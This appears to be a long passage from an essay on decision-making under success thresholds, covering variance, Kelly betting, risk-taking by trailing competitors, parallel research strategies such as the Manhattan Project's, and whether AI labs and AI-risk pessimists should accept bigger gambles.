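Under the threshold rule, a wider spread helps only if it raises the probability of clearing the threshold. In the earlier examples, the spread was in an underlying quantity, such as the number of seeds a bird collects. Someone who puts the chance of survival at 30 per cent could easily misapply the rule by treating that chance as a score below the threshold and favouring anything that widens its spread. A plan that moves the chance to either 10 or 50 per cent, with equal probability, leaves it at 30 per cent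 overall. A plan that moves it to either 5 or 60 per cent, again with equal probability, is better, but only because the average is 32.5 per cent.

In this situation, the probability of survival determines the variance. If survival counts as 1 and ruin as 0, the variance is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability of survival, so two plans with the same *p* have the same variance. A mean-preserving spread is also impossible, because all the probability is already at the two ends. Siegrist gives the equivalent formula for the gambler, who always ends with either the target or nothing. At bad odds, bold play leaves the gambler with a more variable final fortune than small stakes do, but only because the chance of success is closer to a half.

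Uncertainty about the probability does matter if people can resolve it before committing to a plan. Suppose they can find out whether the second plan gives them a 20 or an 80 per cent chance of survival, and can still switch to the first plan, which gives them 50 per cent. Half the time they will learn that it's 80 per cent and use the second plan, and the rest of the time they will use the first. Their overall chance of survival is 65 per cent.

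Variance also matters when people must survive the same danger more than once. With a known 50 per cent chance each time, they survive two rounds 25 per cent of the time. If the chance is equally likely to be 20 or 80 per cent and stays the same in both rounds, they survive both either 4 or 64 per cent of the time, which averages 34 per cent. This is Jensen's inequality again, since the chance of surviving two rounds is the square of the chance of surviving one, and the graph of a square curves upward. If the chance were drawn again before each round, the average would be 25 per cent.

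The limit applies only if all kinds of survival are equally good. If some futures are much better than others, a plan with a lower chance of survival can be better overall. People who value those futures differently will disagree about such a plan even if they agree on the probabilities.

### Repeated bets and later choices

The result of one choice often determines what is available for the next. Suppose a gambler has $100 and can bet repeatedly at even money with a 60 per cent chance of winning. Each dollar staked gains 20 cents on average, so staking everything every time maximises the average result. After ten rounds, the gambler's average fortune would be about $619, but there would be a 99.4 per cent chance of having nothing and a 0.6 per cent chance of having $102,400. *Conditional Rényi Divergences and Horse Betting* makes the same point about a bettor who puts all their money on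 one horse to maximise the expected return, and goes broke if it loses.

In 1956 John Kelly worked out how much a gambler should bet each time to make their money grow fastest in the long run. *A Quantum Double-or-Nothing Game* explains that for even-money bets with a winning chance of *p*, the gambler should bet a fraction 2*p* − 1 of their current money. With a 60 per cent chance of winning, they should bet a fifth.

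In a typical run of 100 bets, the gambler wins 60 and loses 40. Starting with $100, they finish with about $450 if they stake a tenth of their money each time, about $750 if they stake a fifth, and about $78 if they stake two-fifths. If they stake half, they finish with about $3, even though the average over all possible runs is more than $1.3 million, because a few very lucky runs produce enormous fortunes. Losses hurt growth more than gains of the same size help it. For example, a gambler who loses half their money must double what is left to recover.

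Kelly's rule suits someone who wants long-run growth and can wait for it, but other aims call for different stakes. *A new long-term measure of sustainable growth under uncertainty* divides average growth by its spread, and by that measure the gambler with the same 60 per cent odds shouldn't bet at all. Under Kelly's rule, a gambler with 40 per cent odds shouldn't bet either, but that advice doesn't help the gambler who will be killed for failing to repay a debt.

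A risk that could end the whole series should usually be taken late. Weitzman describes a miner with one digging machine, which may break down for good after any mine. The miner should begin with the mine that has the most gold for each percentage point of breakdown risk. Suppose one mine holds 100 ounces with a 50 per cent risk, and another holds 40 ounces with a 10 per cent risk. Starting with the smaller mine yields an average of 40 + 0.9 × 100 = 130 ounces, compared with 100 + 0.5 × 40 = 120 ounces for starting with the larger one.

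The same reasoning applies to a desperate gamble that can be postponed. Suppose someone can take a gamble now that has a 30 per cent chance of saving them, and will die if it fails. If they wait a year, there is a 40 per cent chance that they will find a plan that works 80 per cent of the time, and otherwise they can still take the original gamble. Waiting gives them a 50 per cent chance (0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.3), so it is the better choice unless the year carries at least a 40 per cent risk of death. If the gamble will no longer be available after the year, waiting gives them only a 32 per cent chance, and a risk of death above about 6 per cent during the year would make it the worse choice.

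## Studies of competitors who gamble and projects that try several methods at once

Under the threshold rule, someone likely to miss a target can gain from a wider spread of results. Sport and finance are good places to study whether people who are behind actually take more risk, because both have detailed records of who was behind and what they did next.

### Weightlifters

In a weightlifting competition, each athlete gets three attempts at each of two lifts, and the heaviest successful attempt at each lift counts. Attempting a heavier weight can earn a better score but is more likely to fail. Athletes announce the weight before each attempt, so researchers can see how much risk they chose separately from how well they performed.

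Genakos and Pagliero (2012), in *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments*, analyzed 41,550 attempted lifts by 3,763 weightlifters at Olympic Games and World and European Championships from 1990 to 2006. Stronger lifters tend to rank higher and announce heavier weights, so comparing leaders with followers would be misleading. Genakos and Pagliero therefore tracked how each athlete's choices changed with their rank during a single competition. An athlete's best and worst ranks in a competition were 6.4 places apart on average.

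Athletes took more risk as they slipped from first place to sixth. They announced lifts at least 1.8 kilograms heavier in sixth place than in first, according to the estimates that best allow for the effect of earlier attempts on rank. Simpler estimates put the difference below one kilogram. The extra risk shrank further down the ranking and disappeared below seventeenth place, perhaps because hardly any lift would have won those athletes a medal. The biggest differences between neighbouring ranks were between first and second place and between third and fourth, the cutoff for a medal.

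These were small gambles. Each extra kilogram lowered the chance of success by about one percentage point, so 1.8 kilograms cost about two points.

Leaders also performed worse. At a given weight, an athlete was at least 10 per cent more likely to succeed when ranked sixth than when ranked first. Genakos and Pagliero suspect that pressure is the cause, since success rates were also lower at more prestigious competitions. They conclude that telling competitors their ranks hinders the leaders and makes those just behind take more risk. This is weak evidence on whether AI labs should know one another's progress, because the lifters always knew the ranking, so there were no competitions with hidden ranks for comparison.

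*Leading-Effect, Risk-Taking and Sabotage in Two-Stage Tournaments* found no support for the pattern among professional sports teams that had fallen behind in the first of two stages.

### Fund managers

Investors tend to put new money into the mutual funds that did best over the calendar year, as *Strategic Mutual Fund Tournaments* (2024) explains, so a manager who is behind in June has a reason to take more risk before December. Brown, Harlow and Starks (1996), in *Of Tournaments and Temptations*, tested this on 334 American growth funds from 1976 to 1991. They found that funds behind at mid-year increased their volatility (how much their returns swing) more in the second half than funds that were ahead.

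Later studies disagreed about whether the effect was real. Schwarz (2012), in *Mutual Fund Tournaments*, showed that a statistical bias could produce it even if no manager reacted to being behind. In a year when shares rise, for example, funds that happen to hold unusually risky shares will often be ahead in June. If their risk then drifts back to its normal level, the trailing funds will seem, by comparison, to have taken on more risk. Schwarz corrected for this bias and still found that trailing managers increased their risk.

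The effect is small among hedge funds. *The Who and How of Hedge Fund Risk Shifting*, a working paper from the US Office of Financial Research, found that funds at the bottom of the mid-year ranking were only 0.2 per cent more volatile in the second half of the year than funds at the top. The best performers also increased their risk, which a desire to catch up can't explain.

An athlete who misses a lift bears most of the loss, but a fund manager gambles mainly with other people's money. Suppose a manager charges 1 per cent a year on a fund of $100 million and can take a gamble that is equally likely to gain 10 per cent or lose 12 per cent. If it succeeds, the fund's high ranking attracts $50 million from new investors. The manager's fee will be $1.6 million if the gamble succeeds and $880,000 if it fails, an average of $1.24 million, compared with $1 million for doing nothing. The manager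 therefore gains on average from the gamble, while the existing investors lose an average of $1 million.

### Firms in research races

Firms rarely announce how risky their research is, so economists have often used models to study research races. *R&D Competition When Firms Choose Variance* (Cabral, 2003) models two firms that repeatedly choose between a safe and a risky technology. Under certain conditions, the leader chooses the safe technology and the follower chooses the risky one.

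The earlier model in *Increasing Dominance With No Efficiency Effect* (Cabral, 2000) explains why a follower might choose a method that is less likely to work. Suppose method A has a 50 per cent chance of moving a lab one step forward and method B has a 40 per cent chance. If both labs use A, they succeed or fail together, so the follower never catches up. If the leader uses A and the follower uses B, their results are independent. The follower then gains a step on the leader 20 per cent of the time (0.4 × 0.5) and falls a step further behind 30 per cent of the time (0.5 × 0.6). On average the follower loses ground, but it has some chance of catching up.

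The leader wants to copy the follower, because it would lose more if the follower caught up than it would gain from a longer lead. Cabral compares this to a sailing race between two boats, where the leading boat stays close to the other so that both meet the same wind. The follower wants to differ from the leader, so each has to make its choice hard to predict. When A is slightly better than B, both labs sometimes use each method, but the leader uses A more often. When A is much better, both always use A.

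Cabral's result depends on having only two competitors, since a boat can't stay close to five others that sail in different directions. More than two companies build frontier AI, so the model fits them only loosely. Cabral also suspects that a leader who could see the follower's choice in advance would pull further ahead. If so, a lab could benefit from learning which method a rival was trying, even without learning how it worked.

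Other models refine the prediction. In *Hail Mary Pass* (2023), the follower stays in the race only if it is close enough to catch up with a risky move. Cabral and Anderson, in *Dynamic Competition with Choice of Variance*, find that both sides may take risks when neither is far ahead, so one of them soon dominates. In *Dynamic Patent Races with Risky Choices*, the follower is also more likely to take the riskier path, but the leader invests more.

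Real people may be more cautious than the firms in these models. Carson, Graff Zivin and colleagues (2020), in *The Risk of Caution*, ran three experiments in which master's students in business and technology made decisions about research projects. The payments favoured riskier projects, but the students routinely chose ones with more predictable results, according to UC San Diego's *Aversion to Risk by R&D Managers May Hurt U.S. Economic Prospects*. The students weren't on a company's board or trailing a rival, but their choices suggest that rewarding people for taking risks is not always enough to make them do so.

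### Leaders who gamble to keep office

Political scientists describe a similar temptation for presidents and prime ministers. *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection* (Downs and Rocke, 1994) uses a formal model to study leaders who know much more than the public about a foreign intervention. A leader who expects to be thrown out for losing a war may keep fighting, because a worse defeat would hardly hurt them further and a victory might keep them in office.

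Suppose a president is losing a war over a border province. If the president settles now, the country will lose the province and voters will remove the president. Fighting for another year will kill 50,000 people and has a one-in-five chance of winning the province back. Fighting on raises the president's chance of staying in office from zero to 20 per cent, but the 50,000 people die whether or not the country wins. Voters can't easily tell whether the president believes the war is worth continuing or just wants to keep the job.

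In *Peace at What Price?*, Croco supports part of this account with statistics and case studies. Leaders responsible for a war are more inclined to prolong it, even when they are likely to lose. A new leader who had no part in starting it can make peace without admitting a mistake.

However, *Peace through Insecurity* analysed all leaders from 1919 to 1992 and found that those at greater risk of losing office were less likely to start an international crisis. Starting a crisis endangers whatever chance a leader still has of staying in office, whereas a leader who is already losing a war may have little chance left to protect.

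The studies of sport and finance are good evidence that people who are behind sometimes take more risk, but they can't show that this is right when others would bear the losses. A weightlifter can reasonably risk a medal, but a higher expected fee doesn't justify a fund manager making a bad bet with investors' money, or a president's career the deaths of soldiers. An AI lab that skipped safety tests to catch up would be more like the manager or the president, because people outside the company could suffer much of the harm from an accident.

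### Paying for several methods at once

A follower's gamble can help outsiders. In the example with methods A and B, the chance that at least one lab moves forward is 50 per cent if both use A, but 70 per cent if one uses A and the other uses B. Someone who needs the technology and doesn't care who invents it would prefer the labs to try different methods. A single organisation can get the same benefit by paying for several methods and keeping the best.

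The economist Richard Nelson analysed this strategy at RAND. *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) retells an example from Nelson's 1961 paper, in which an air force wants a new fighter. A prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months. It has a 40 per cent chance of being a good design, which takes another $50 million and 20 months to finish. Otherwise it is a poor design, which takes another $100 million and 50 months.

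With one prototype, the average cost is $90 million (10 + 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 100). With two at once, the chance that at least one is good rises to 64 per cent, and the average cost falls to $88 million because the air force is less often stuck with a poor design. The same calculation gives the other parallel cases:

| Strategy | Average cost | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| One prototype | $90.0 million | 58.0 months |
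| Two at once | $88.0 million | 50.8 months |
| Three at once | $90.8 million | 46.5 months |
| Four at once | $96.5 million | 43.9 months |
| Up to three, one after another | $80.4 million | 65.7 months |

If each month of delay costs the air force $1 million, building three prototypes at once is the best choice. Scherer added the last row, which Nelson had left out. Building a second prototype only if the first disappoints is cheaper than any of the parallel options, but it is the slowest. The main reason to pay for several methods at once is therefore to finish sooner.

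In *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, Nelson (1959) recommends trying several methods at once when the technical advance is large, nobody knows which method is best, and prototypes are cheap compared with the finished system. Early RAND research found little benefit in running more than three or four attempts at once. But if each attempt is cheap and unlikely to work, many more can be worthwhile. DuPont made 81 compounds in the search that led to nylon, and took five of them further. Scherer calculated that if each attempt has a 5 per cent chance of success, a project needs about 60 attempts for a 95 per cent chance that at least one works. The cheapest way to spread these over six periods is to start with six attempts and increase the number each time, so that an early success saves the cost of the larger later rounds.

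### The Manhattan Project's routes to a bomb

In 1942 the leaders of the Manhattan Project had five possible ways to produce material for a bomb, and expected each to cost about $100 million. They could not reliably tell which was best. James Conant, a chemist who helped direct the project, warned that if they dropped some methods, they might be "betting on the slower horse unconsciously". The scientists also did not know how much material a bomb needed, and told General Groves that their estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction.

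One of the five was the centrifuge, which separates uranium by spinning it. In December 1941 it had looked like one of the two best methods. By late October 1942, according to the Nuclear Museum, Conant considered it the "weakest horse", and the leaders dropped it despite long resistance from its supporters. It later became the favourite method of poorer countries that wanted to enrich uranium, so it was sound even though the project couldn't make it work in time.

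*The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty* (Lenfle, 2011) describes how the Manhattan Project's leaders treated the other methods of producing bomb material as competitors until mid-1944, and nearly ended up with nothing. No method of separating uranium-235 was producing material enriched enough for the simple gun-type bomb, which Los Alamos had made its first priority. Plutonium was on its way, but tests showed that it would not work in that bomb, and the project had no working design for it. By then the project was spending $100 million a month, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*.

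Two things saved it. Oppenheimer had kept a small group working on implosion as a backup, and in July 1944 he took two weeks to reorganise the laboratory around it. He had also suggested to Groves that a method called thermal diffusion, which the project's leaders had rejected early on, could enrich uranium slightly before it went into the other plants. The Navy already had a small version. Groves gave a contractor 90 days to build a much larger one, and the managers then connected the uranium plants in a chain. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* gives the cost of each plant to the end of 1945:

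| Method | Cost | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Thermal diffusion | $16 million | First, slight enrichment of uranium |
| Gaseous diffusion | $512 million | Further enrichment |
| Electromagnetic separation | $478 million | Final enrichment for the Hiroshima bomb |
| Reactors at Hanford | $390 million | Plutonium for the test bomb and the Nagasaki bomb |

The plants took about three-quarters of the project's $1.9 billion budget, and gaseous diffusion alone cost about five times the original estimate. The least promising method was by far the cheapest. Lenfle thinks that combining the methods very probably saved the uranium bomb. The managers could combine them because every plant produced the same substance at a different strength. They also needed someone who knew about all the methods, and few people did under Groves's secrecy rules.

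The project did not meet Nelson's condition that prototypes be cheap. Groves feared that Germany would get the bomb first, so he skipped the pilot stage and built full-size factories before the research was finished. The United States could afford this only because the whole project cost less than 1 per cent of the country's war spending.

The strategy worked partly because the methods had different problems. Gaseous diffusion lacked a suitable porous barrier to filter the gas, while Hanford was short of uranium fuel for its reactors. Trouble at one plant used up money and skilled staff but did not stop the others, and the leaders could abandon the centrifuge without damaging anything else. But famous successes are a biased sample, and Scherer knows of no systematic evidence on how often organisations use this strategy.

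AI labs can often meet Nelson's conditions better than Groves could. A lab can try ten training methods on small models, at a fraction of the cost of a full training run, and drop the nine that do worst, but it can't undo the damage from an incident like the break-in at Hugging Face.

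## Whether people who expect AI to go badly should take bigger gambles

Some people who work on AI risk expect advanced AI to end in disaster unless something changes. They may feel like the gambler who owes money to the mafia, for whom small, careful bets almost guarantee failure. Their argument for bigger gambles runs as follows:

1. On the present course, AI development will probably fall short of what a good outcome requires.
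2. Only passing that bar matters. Every failure is equally bad and every success equally good.
3. Some available action would spread the possible results more widely without lowering their average much.
4. Therefore, people should take that action.

If results follow a bell curve, the first three statements support the fourth, as long as the bar applies to something like how well developers can control an AI, not to the chance of survival itself.

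Start-up founders reason this way when their company is about to run out of money. The story goes that in FedEx's early days, founder Frederick Smith failed to get a crucial loan, took the company's last $5,000 to Las Vegas and won $27,000 at blackjack, which covered a $24,000 fuel bill. The bet made sense if FedEx was going to close anyway. But FedEx could lose only what it had left, and people tell the story because Smith won.

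### Less time, more risk

A related argument for bigger gambles is that time may be short. In the forum post *AGI Timelines in Governance*, simeon_c (2022) was 75 per cent confident that the best strategies would have more variance if AGI arrived before 2030 than if it arrived later. With little time left, people can't compare many strategies or wait for slow, safe ones to work. Suppose a funder badly wants a certain organisation to exist, but the only available founders are good rather than ideal. The funder should probably wait a couple of years for better founders if AGI is 15 years away, but fund these ones now if it is five years away.

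This claim is much milder than the numbered argument. It doesn't assume that AI will go badly, and the examples are mostly about acting sooner. A mediocre founder may waste a grant but is unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

A commenter called alexrjl objected that nobody knows when AGI will come, so planning for a single date makes gambles look better than they are. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that AGI comes early. A rushed campaign would raise the chance of a good outcome by four percentage points if it does, but lower it by three if it doesn't, because the campaign would annoy governments whose help is needed later. On average the campaign does harm (0.3 × 4 − 0.7 × 3 = −0.9), though it looks good to someone who is sure AGI will come early. simeon_c agreed that large funders should prepare for a range of dates, but thought individuals and small organisations couldn't, and that funders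 were generally too cautious.

People also argue that work on AI risk achieves more if AGI is close, which would justify giving the early dates extra weight. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note, questions this.

### Is failure the default?

Experts disagree widely about the first premise. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) lists estimates of the risk from advanced AI by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to study the subject (over 95 per cent), the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton (about 50 per cent) and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (10 to 25 per cent). *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites a 2023 estimate of 20 per cent by another pioneer, Yoshua Bengio. It also cites a 2023 survey in which 38 per cent of researchers gave at least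 a 10 per cent chance to an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform people at every task. These estimates do not all refer to the same outcome, since a catastrophe need not mean extinction.

The threshold rule clearly supports more variance only at Yudkowsky's estimate. At Hinton's 50 per cent, a wider bell curve makes no difference. Amodei and Bengio think a good outcome is more likely than not, so under the same rule they should avoid gambles.

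Pessimists also need to allow for being wrong. If the average result is three standard deviations below the bar for success, doubling the spread raises the chance of success from 0.1 to 6.7 per cent. But if the average is one standard deviation above the bar, the same gamble lowers the chance from 84 to 69 per cent. A pessimist weighing these two possibilities would have to be about 70 per cent sure of the first for the gamble to be worthwhile. If the pessimistic estimate were only one standard deviation below the bar, 50 per cent would be enough. A nearly hopeless situation is therefore a weaker reason to gamble than it seems, because the gamble adds little to the chance of success even if the pessimist is right.

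### Outcomes between success and extinction

The second premise treats all failures alike. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a future in which people remain numerous and prosperous but permanently lose any real influence over where civilisation is going. Whether that counts as an existential catastrophe depends partly on which kinds of influence matter. Some outcomes could also be worse than extinction, such as a permanent and very cruel dictatorship.

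Suppose the present course has a 20 per cent chance of a fully good future, a 70 per cent chance of comfortable powerlessness and a 10 per cent chance of extinction. A gamble would change this to a 35 per cent chance of a fully good future and a 65 per cent chance of extinction. Someone who values a fully good future at 100, comfortable powerlessness at 40 and extinction at 0 should refuse the gamble, because its expected value is 35 and the present course's is 48. If they valued comfortable powerlessness at only 10, the present course's expected value would fall to 27 and they should accept.

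### Plans that are simply worse

The third premise causes the most trouble in practice, because people often call a plan "high-variance" when it just has a worse average outcome. A company that skips safety tests adds ways for its AI to fail but gains no new way to control it. By contrast, funding an unusual line of safety research that will probably come to nothing adds a new way to succeed, and failure wastes only money and some researchers' time. Pessimists can support many such projects without endangering anyone.

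Although Yudkowsky was more pessimistic than almost anyone, he argued against desperate gambles in "Death with Dignity", a post published on April Fools' Day 2022 but apparently meant seriously. He thought humanity would almost certainly fail to control advanced AI, but still advised people to try to improve the odds of survival and to measure their work by how much it did so. On his scale, raising the chance of survival from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000 counts for about as much as raising it from 1 in 3 to 1 in 2.

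Yudkowsky warned about plans that work only if some convenient assumption is true. A person who thinks everyone will die unless the assumption holds may decide to act as if it does, then do the same when they meet another unpleasant fact. If they make three such assumptions, each with a one-in-five chance of being true, they are planning for a world that has less than a 1 per cent chance of being the real one. Yudkowsky thought a person could justify only one such bet, if any.

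He also expected most surprises to be unwelcome. When engineers misunderstand something basic about rockets, the rocket explodes early rather than flying further than planned on half the fuel. He thought a plan for controlling AI that seems to have a 40 per cent chance of working really has no chance. That is too strong as a general rule, since he gives no data for it and it would also rule out most cautious plans. But it is plausible that plans are less likely to work than they seem, because people tend to overrate their own plans and nobody has yet tested one on an AI much more capable than its makers.

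Desperate schemes also use up money, staff and trust that less dramatic work needs. Yudkowsky thought that if humanity did survive, it would probably be because some people had stayed realistic and were ready to use unexpected good news. A group that had lied to the public or bet everything on one scheme would be badly placed to do that. *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* shares his pessimism and his aim but argues that the talk of dying is demotivating. In card games, an out is a card that would still let a losing player win. The disagreement is mainly about morale, and Yudkowsky's warning against counting on three lucky breaks in a row applies to playing to your outs too.

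### When several groups gamble at once

When several groups gamble at once, like the laboratories looking for a vaccine, they raise both the chance of a success and the chance of an accident. If five labs each try a risky method of controlling a very capable AI, and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 41 per cent. But if any failure would be a catastrophe for everyone, all five must succeed to avoid one, and the chance of that is one in 100,000.

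Gambles can also cancel out. If ten donors back ten different risky projects and the benefits add up, some projects will do well and others badly, so the total will be fairly predictable. Donors who wanted a wide spread of outcomes would have to agree to put all their money into the same project. Few people would call that wise, which suggests that most of them want several attempts at a breakthrough.

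When any one group can act for everybody, the boldest group decides what happens. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows why this leads to too much action even if everyone means well. In its model, each person estimates a proposal's value with some random error and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. If the true value is −1 and the errors have a standard deviation of 1, one person has a 16 per cent chance of wrongly thinking the proposal is good. With four people, the chance that at least one makes this mistake and acts is about 50 per cent.

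Many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia in 1859, but it took only one to do it. Thomas Austin, a landowner, imported a dozen or two for hunting, and their descendants stripped large areas of farmland. It likewise takes only one person or group to reveal a secret. Probably only four governments knew how the hydrogen bomb worked until the late 1970s, when staff at an American magazine, *The Progressive*, pieced it together and published it. They thought nuclear secrecy was doing more harm than the information would.

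One remedy is for each person to ask what they should believe if they turn out to be the most enthusiastic member of the group. In one version of the model, a person acting alone should go ahead if their estimate of the action's value is above zero. If two people could act, each should go ahead only if their estimate is above 0.54, and if four could, only if it is above 1. Bostrom and colleagues also suggest sharing evidence, though that is awkward when the evidence is itself the dangerous secret.

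*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* replies that people who defied the majority have often done a lot of good, and Bostrom and colleagues concede that it isn't clear their rule would have helped in the past. Its examples include Ignaz Semmelweis, who made doctors wash their hands, and Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who judged in 1983 that a warning of American missiles was a false alarm. Neither is a good model for a gamble with AI, because Semmelweis could test his idea on one hospital ward and Petrov refused to set off a chain of events that nobody could have reversed. Their cases better support letting people disagree, experiment on a small scale and refuse orders.

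### Treating superintelligence as risky surgery

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) offers a different reason to accept great risks, which doesn't depend on a bar. He compares building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, to a dangerous operation for an otherwise fatal disease. The disease is ageing, which a superintelligence might cure.

Bostrom assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average. A successful superintelligence would cut everyone's death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving them about 1,400 years. If launching it carries a risk *x* of killing everybody, life expectancy rises whenever (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, so any risk below 97 per cent is acceptable. The limit is this high because the assumed gain in life expectancy is so large. If success raised the average only to 60 years, the limit would be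 33 per cent.

Delaying a launch can be worthwhile if safety work lowers the risk in the meantime. In Bostrom's simplest timing model, the best time to launch is when another year of safety work would cut the risk of catastrophe by about 2.5 percentage points, roughly the share of people who would die that year. Suppose the risk starts at 50 per cent. If safety work removes a fifth of the remaining risk each year, the model gives a delay of about seven years, by which time the risk is about 10 per cent. If it removes nine-tenths a year, the delay is less than two years, because most of the work is soon done. If it removes only a hundredth, launching at once is best, because waiting reduces the risk so little.

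Bostrom expects safety work to go fastest just after developers have a finished system to study. He therefore advises moving quickly towards AGI and then being ready to pause for some months, or perhaps a few years, before using it widely.

This doesn't show that humanity should gamble. The calculation counts only the interests of people alive now, and Bostrom notes in his introduction to the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that it leaves out other important factors, including how to minimise the risk of extinction. Without superintelligence, a seriously ill 80-year-old can expect to die within a few years, but humanity may continue for many more generations. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021) found that humanity could rationally accept risks of a few per cent, but that people who cared mainly about their own survival should accept more. Sharing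 safety techniques may therefore not always make the world safer, because it can lower the risk enough that selfish people will launch AGI.

The calculation also treats a 97 per cent chance of killing everyone as the same as killing 97 per cent of people for certain. Bostrom notes that the risk can be read as the expected share of the population that dies. Hardly anyone would agree to kill nearly eight billion people so that the rest could live for 1,400 years, so most people evidently care about more than average life expectancy.

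### People who have not agreed to the risk

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi driver stuck at a rising bridge with a passenger and the passenger's two closest relatives. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1 per cent chance of killing them all. The passenger would refuse, and a driver who jumped without asking would do something worse than misjudge the odds.

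In *Full speed ahead!*, a reply to Bostrom's timing paper, Häggström complains that the paper never mentions consent. Häggström accepts that requiring consent from everyone on Earth would amount to a ban, since somebody would always refuse, but wants at least a solid majority of the world's people to agree before anyone builds superintelligence.

In *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Decker answers that people impose risks on one another all the time, by driving to work or passing on the flu. That is a good reply to the claim that nobody may ever endanger others without permission. But the risk from one car journey is tiny, most people gain from being allowed to drive, and voters can change the speed limit. A company that takes a 10 per cent risk with everyone's life can't defend itself on any of these grounds.

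A harder problem for Häggström is that people would die during a delay they may not have agreed to either. As Bostrom points out, the old, the sick and the very poor have more to gain from an early launch than healthy people in rich countries. A worldwide vote would let a majority decide for them, but that seems much easier to defend than letting a company's board decide, since its members may also stand to gain money and fame.

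The public can't consent to a risk if it doesn't know what a company is building. Someone who builds superintelligence in secret to keep it from a rival state also decides how much risk everyone else should bear.

### How secrecy, leaks and haste change the odds

Secrecy, leaks and haste affect the average outcome, the number of projects and people's ability to correct mistakes, as well as how much outcomes vary. An example with made-up numbers can separate these effects.

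Suppose one company builds the most advanced AI in secret and uses its lead for a year of safety work. The company is equally likely to be careful, with a 90 per cent chance of a good outcome, or careless, with a 30 per cent chance. The average chance of a good outcome is therefore 60 per cent. During the year there is a 4 per cent chance of an unrelated catastrophe. If the company skips the year, it avoids that danger, but the average chance falls to 45 per cent.

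Now suppose a leak lets two rivals catch up, so all three companies skip the year and each independently has a 45 per cent chance of controlling its AI.

| What happens | Chance of a good outcome |
|---|---|
| One secret project takes the year | 58% |
| One project takes the year, and outsiders can raise a careless company's chance to 60% | 72% |
| One secret project skips the year | 45% |
| Three projects skip it, and one success is enough | 83% |
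| Three projects skip it, and the first to finish decides | 45% |
| Three projects skip it, and at least two must succeed | 43% |
| Three projects skip it, and any failure is a disaster | 9% |

Secrecy makes the outcome depend on whether this one company is careful. The spread between 90 and 30 per cent is not useful in itself. It becomes useful in the second case, where outsiders can tell whether the company is careful and correct it if it isn't, but tight secrecy makes that harder.

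The effect of a leak ranges from very good to disastrous, depending on how the projects' results combine. If one well-controlled AI could protect everyone from two badly controlled ones, more projects would help. If a single uncontrolled AI could do irreparable damage, each extra project would add to the risk of catastrophe. Nobody knows which is closer to the truth, and a pessimist has little reason to assume the first. The effect also depends on what leaks. If three companies ran copies of the same stolen weights, their models would share many flaws and tend to succeed or fail together, so all four results for three projects would move towards 45 per cent. A stolen training method would lead to more varied models, whose failures would be less closely linked.

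Spread by itself matters little here. Relying on one hasty project gives a 45 per cent chance of success, while needing at least two of three such projects to succeed gives 43 per cent. Spread would matter more if the outlook were worse. If each project had a 20 per cent chance, the figures would be 20 and 10 per cent, so a pessimist would prefer to depend on one project. But that pessimist might gain as much or more by helping the project do better safety work.

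In the example, haste lowers the chance of a good outcome by 15 percentage points but avoids a 4 per cent danger. It would be worthwhile only if the other dangers of that year came to more than 25 per cent. Those dangers could be large, since Bostrom expects AI systems just short of AGI to make the world more dangerous, for example by helping people to build biological weapons or by setting off a war. Trying to prevent haste can also go wrong. A pause with an exemption for national security could move the work into military programmes with less public oversight, and countries that signed an international ban might continue in secret.

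Bostrom sees fewer of these problems when the front-runner voluntarily uses its lead to pause. This requires no new regulator, and the pause ends by itself when a competitor catches up. It would also come when safety work is likely to achieve the most. But Bostrom thinks current leads are only a few months long, and a single theft could erase that lead before the front-runner could use it for safety work.
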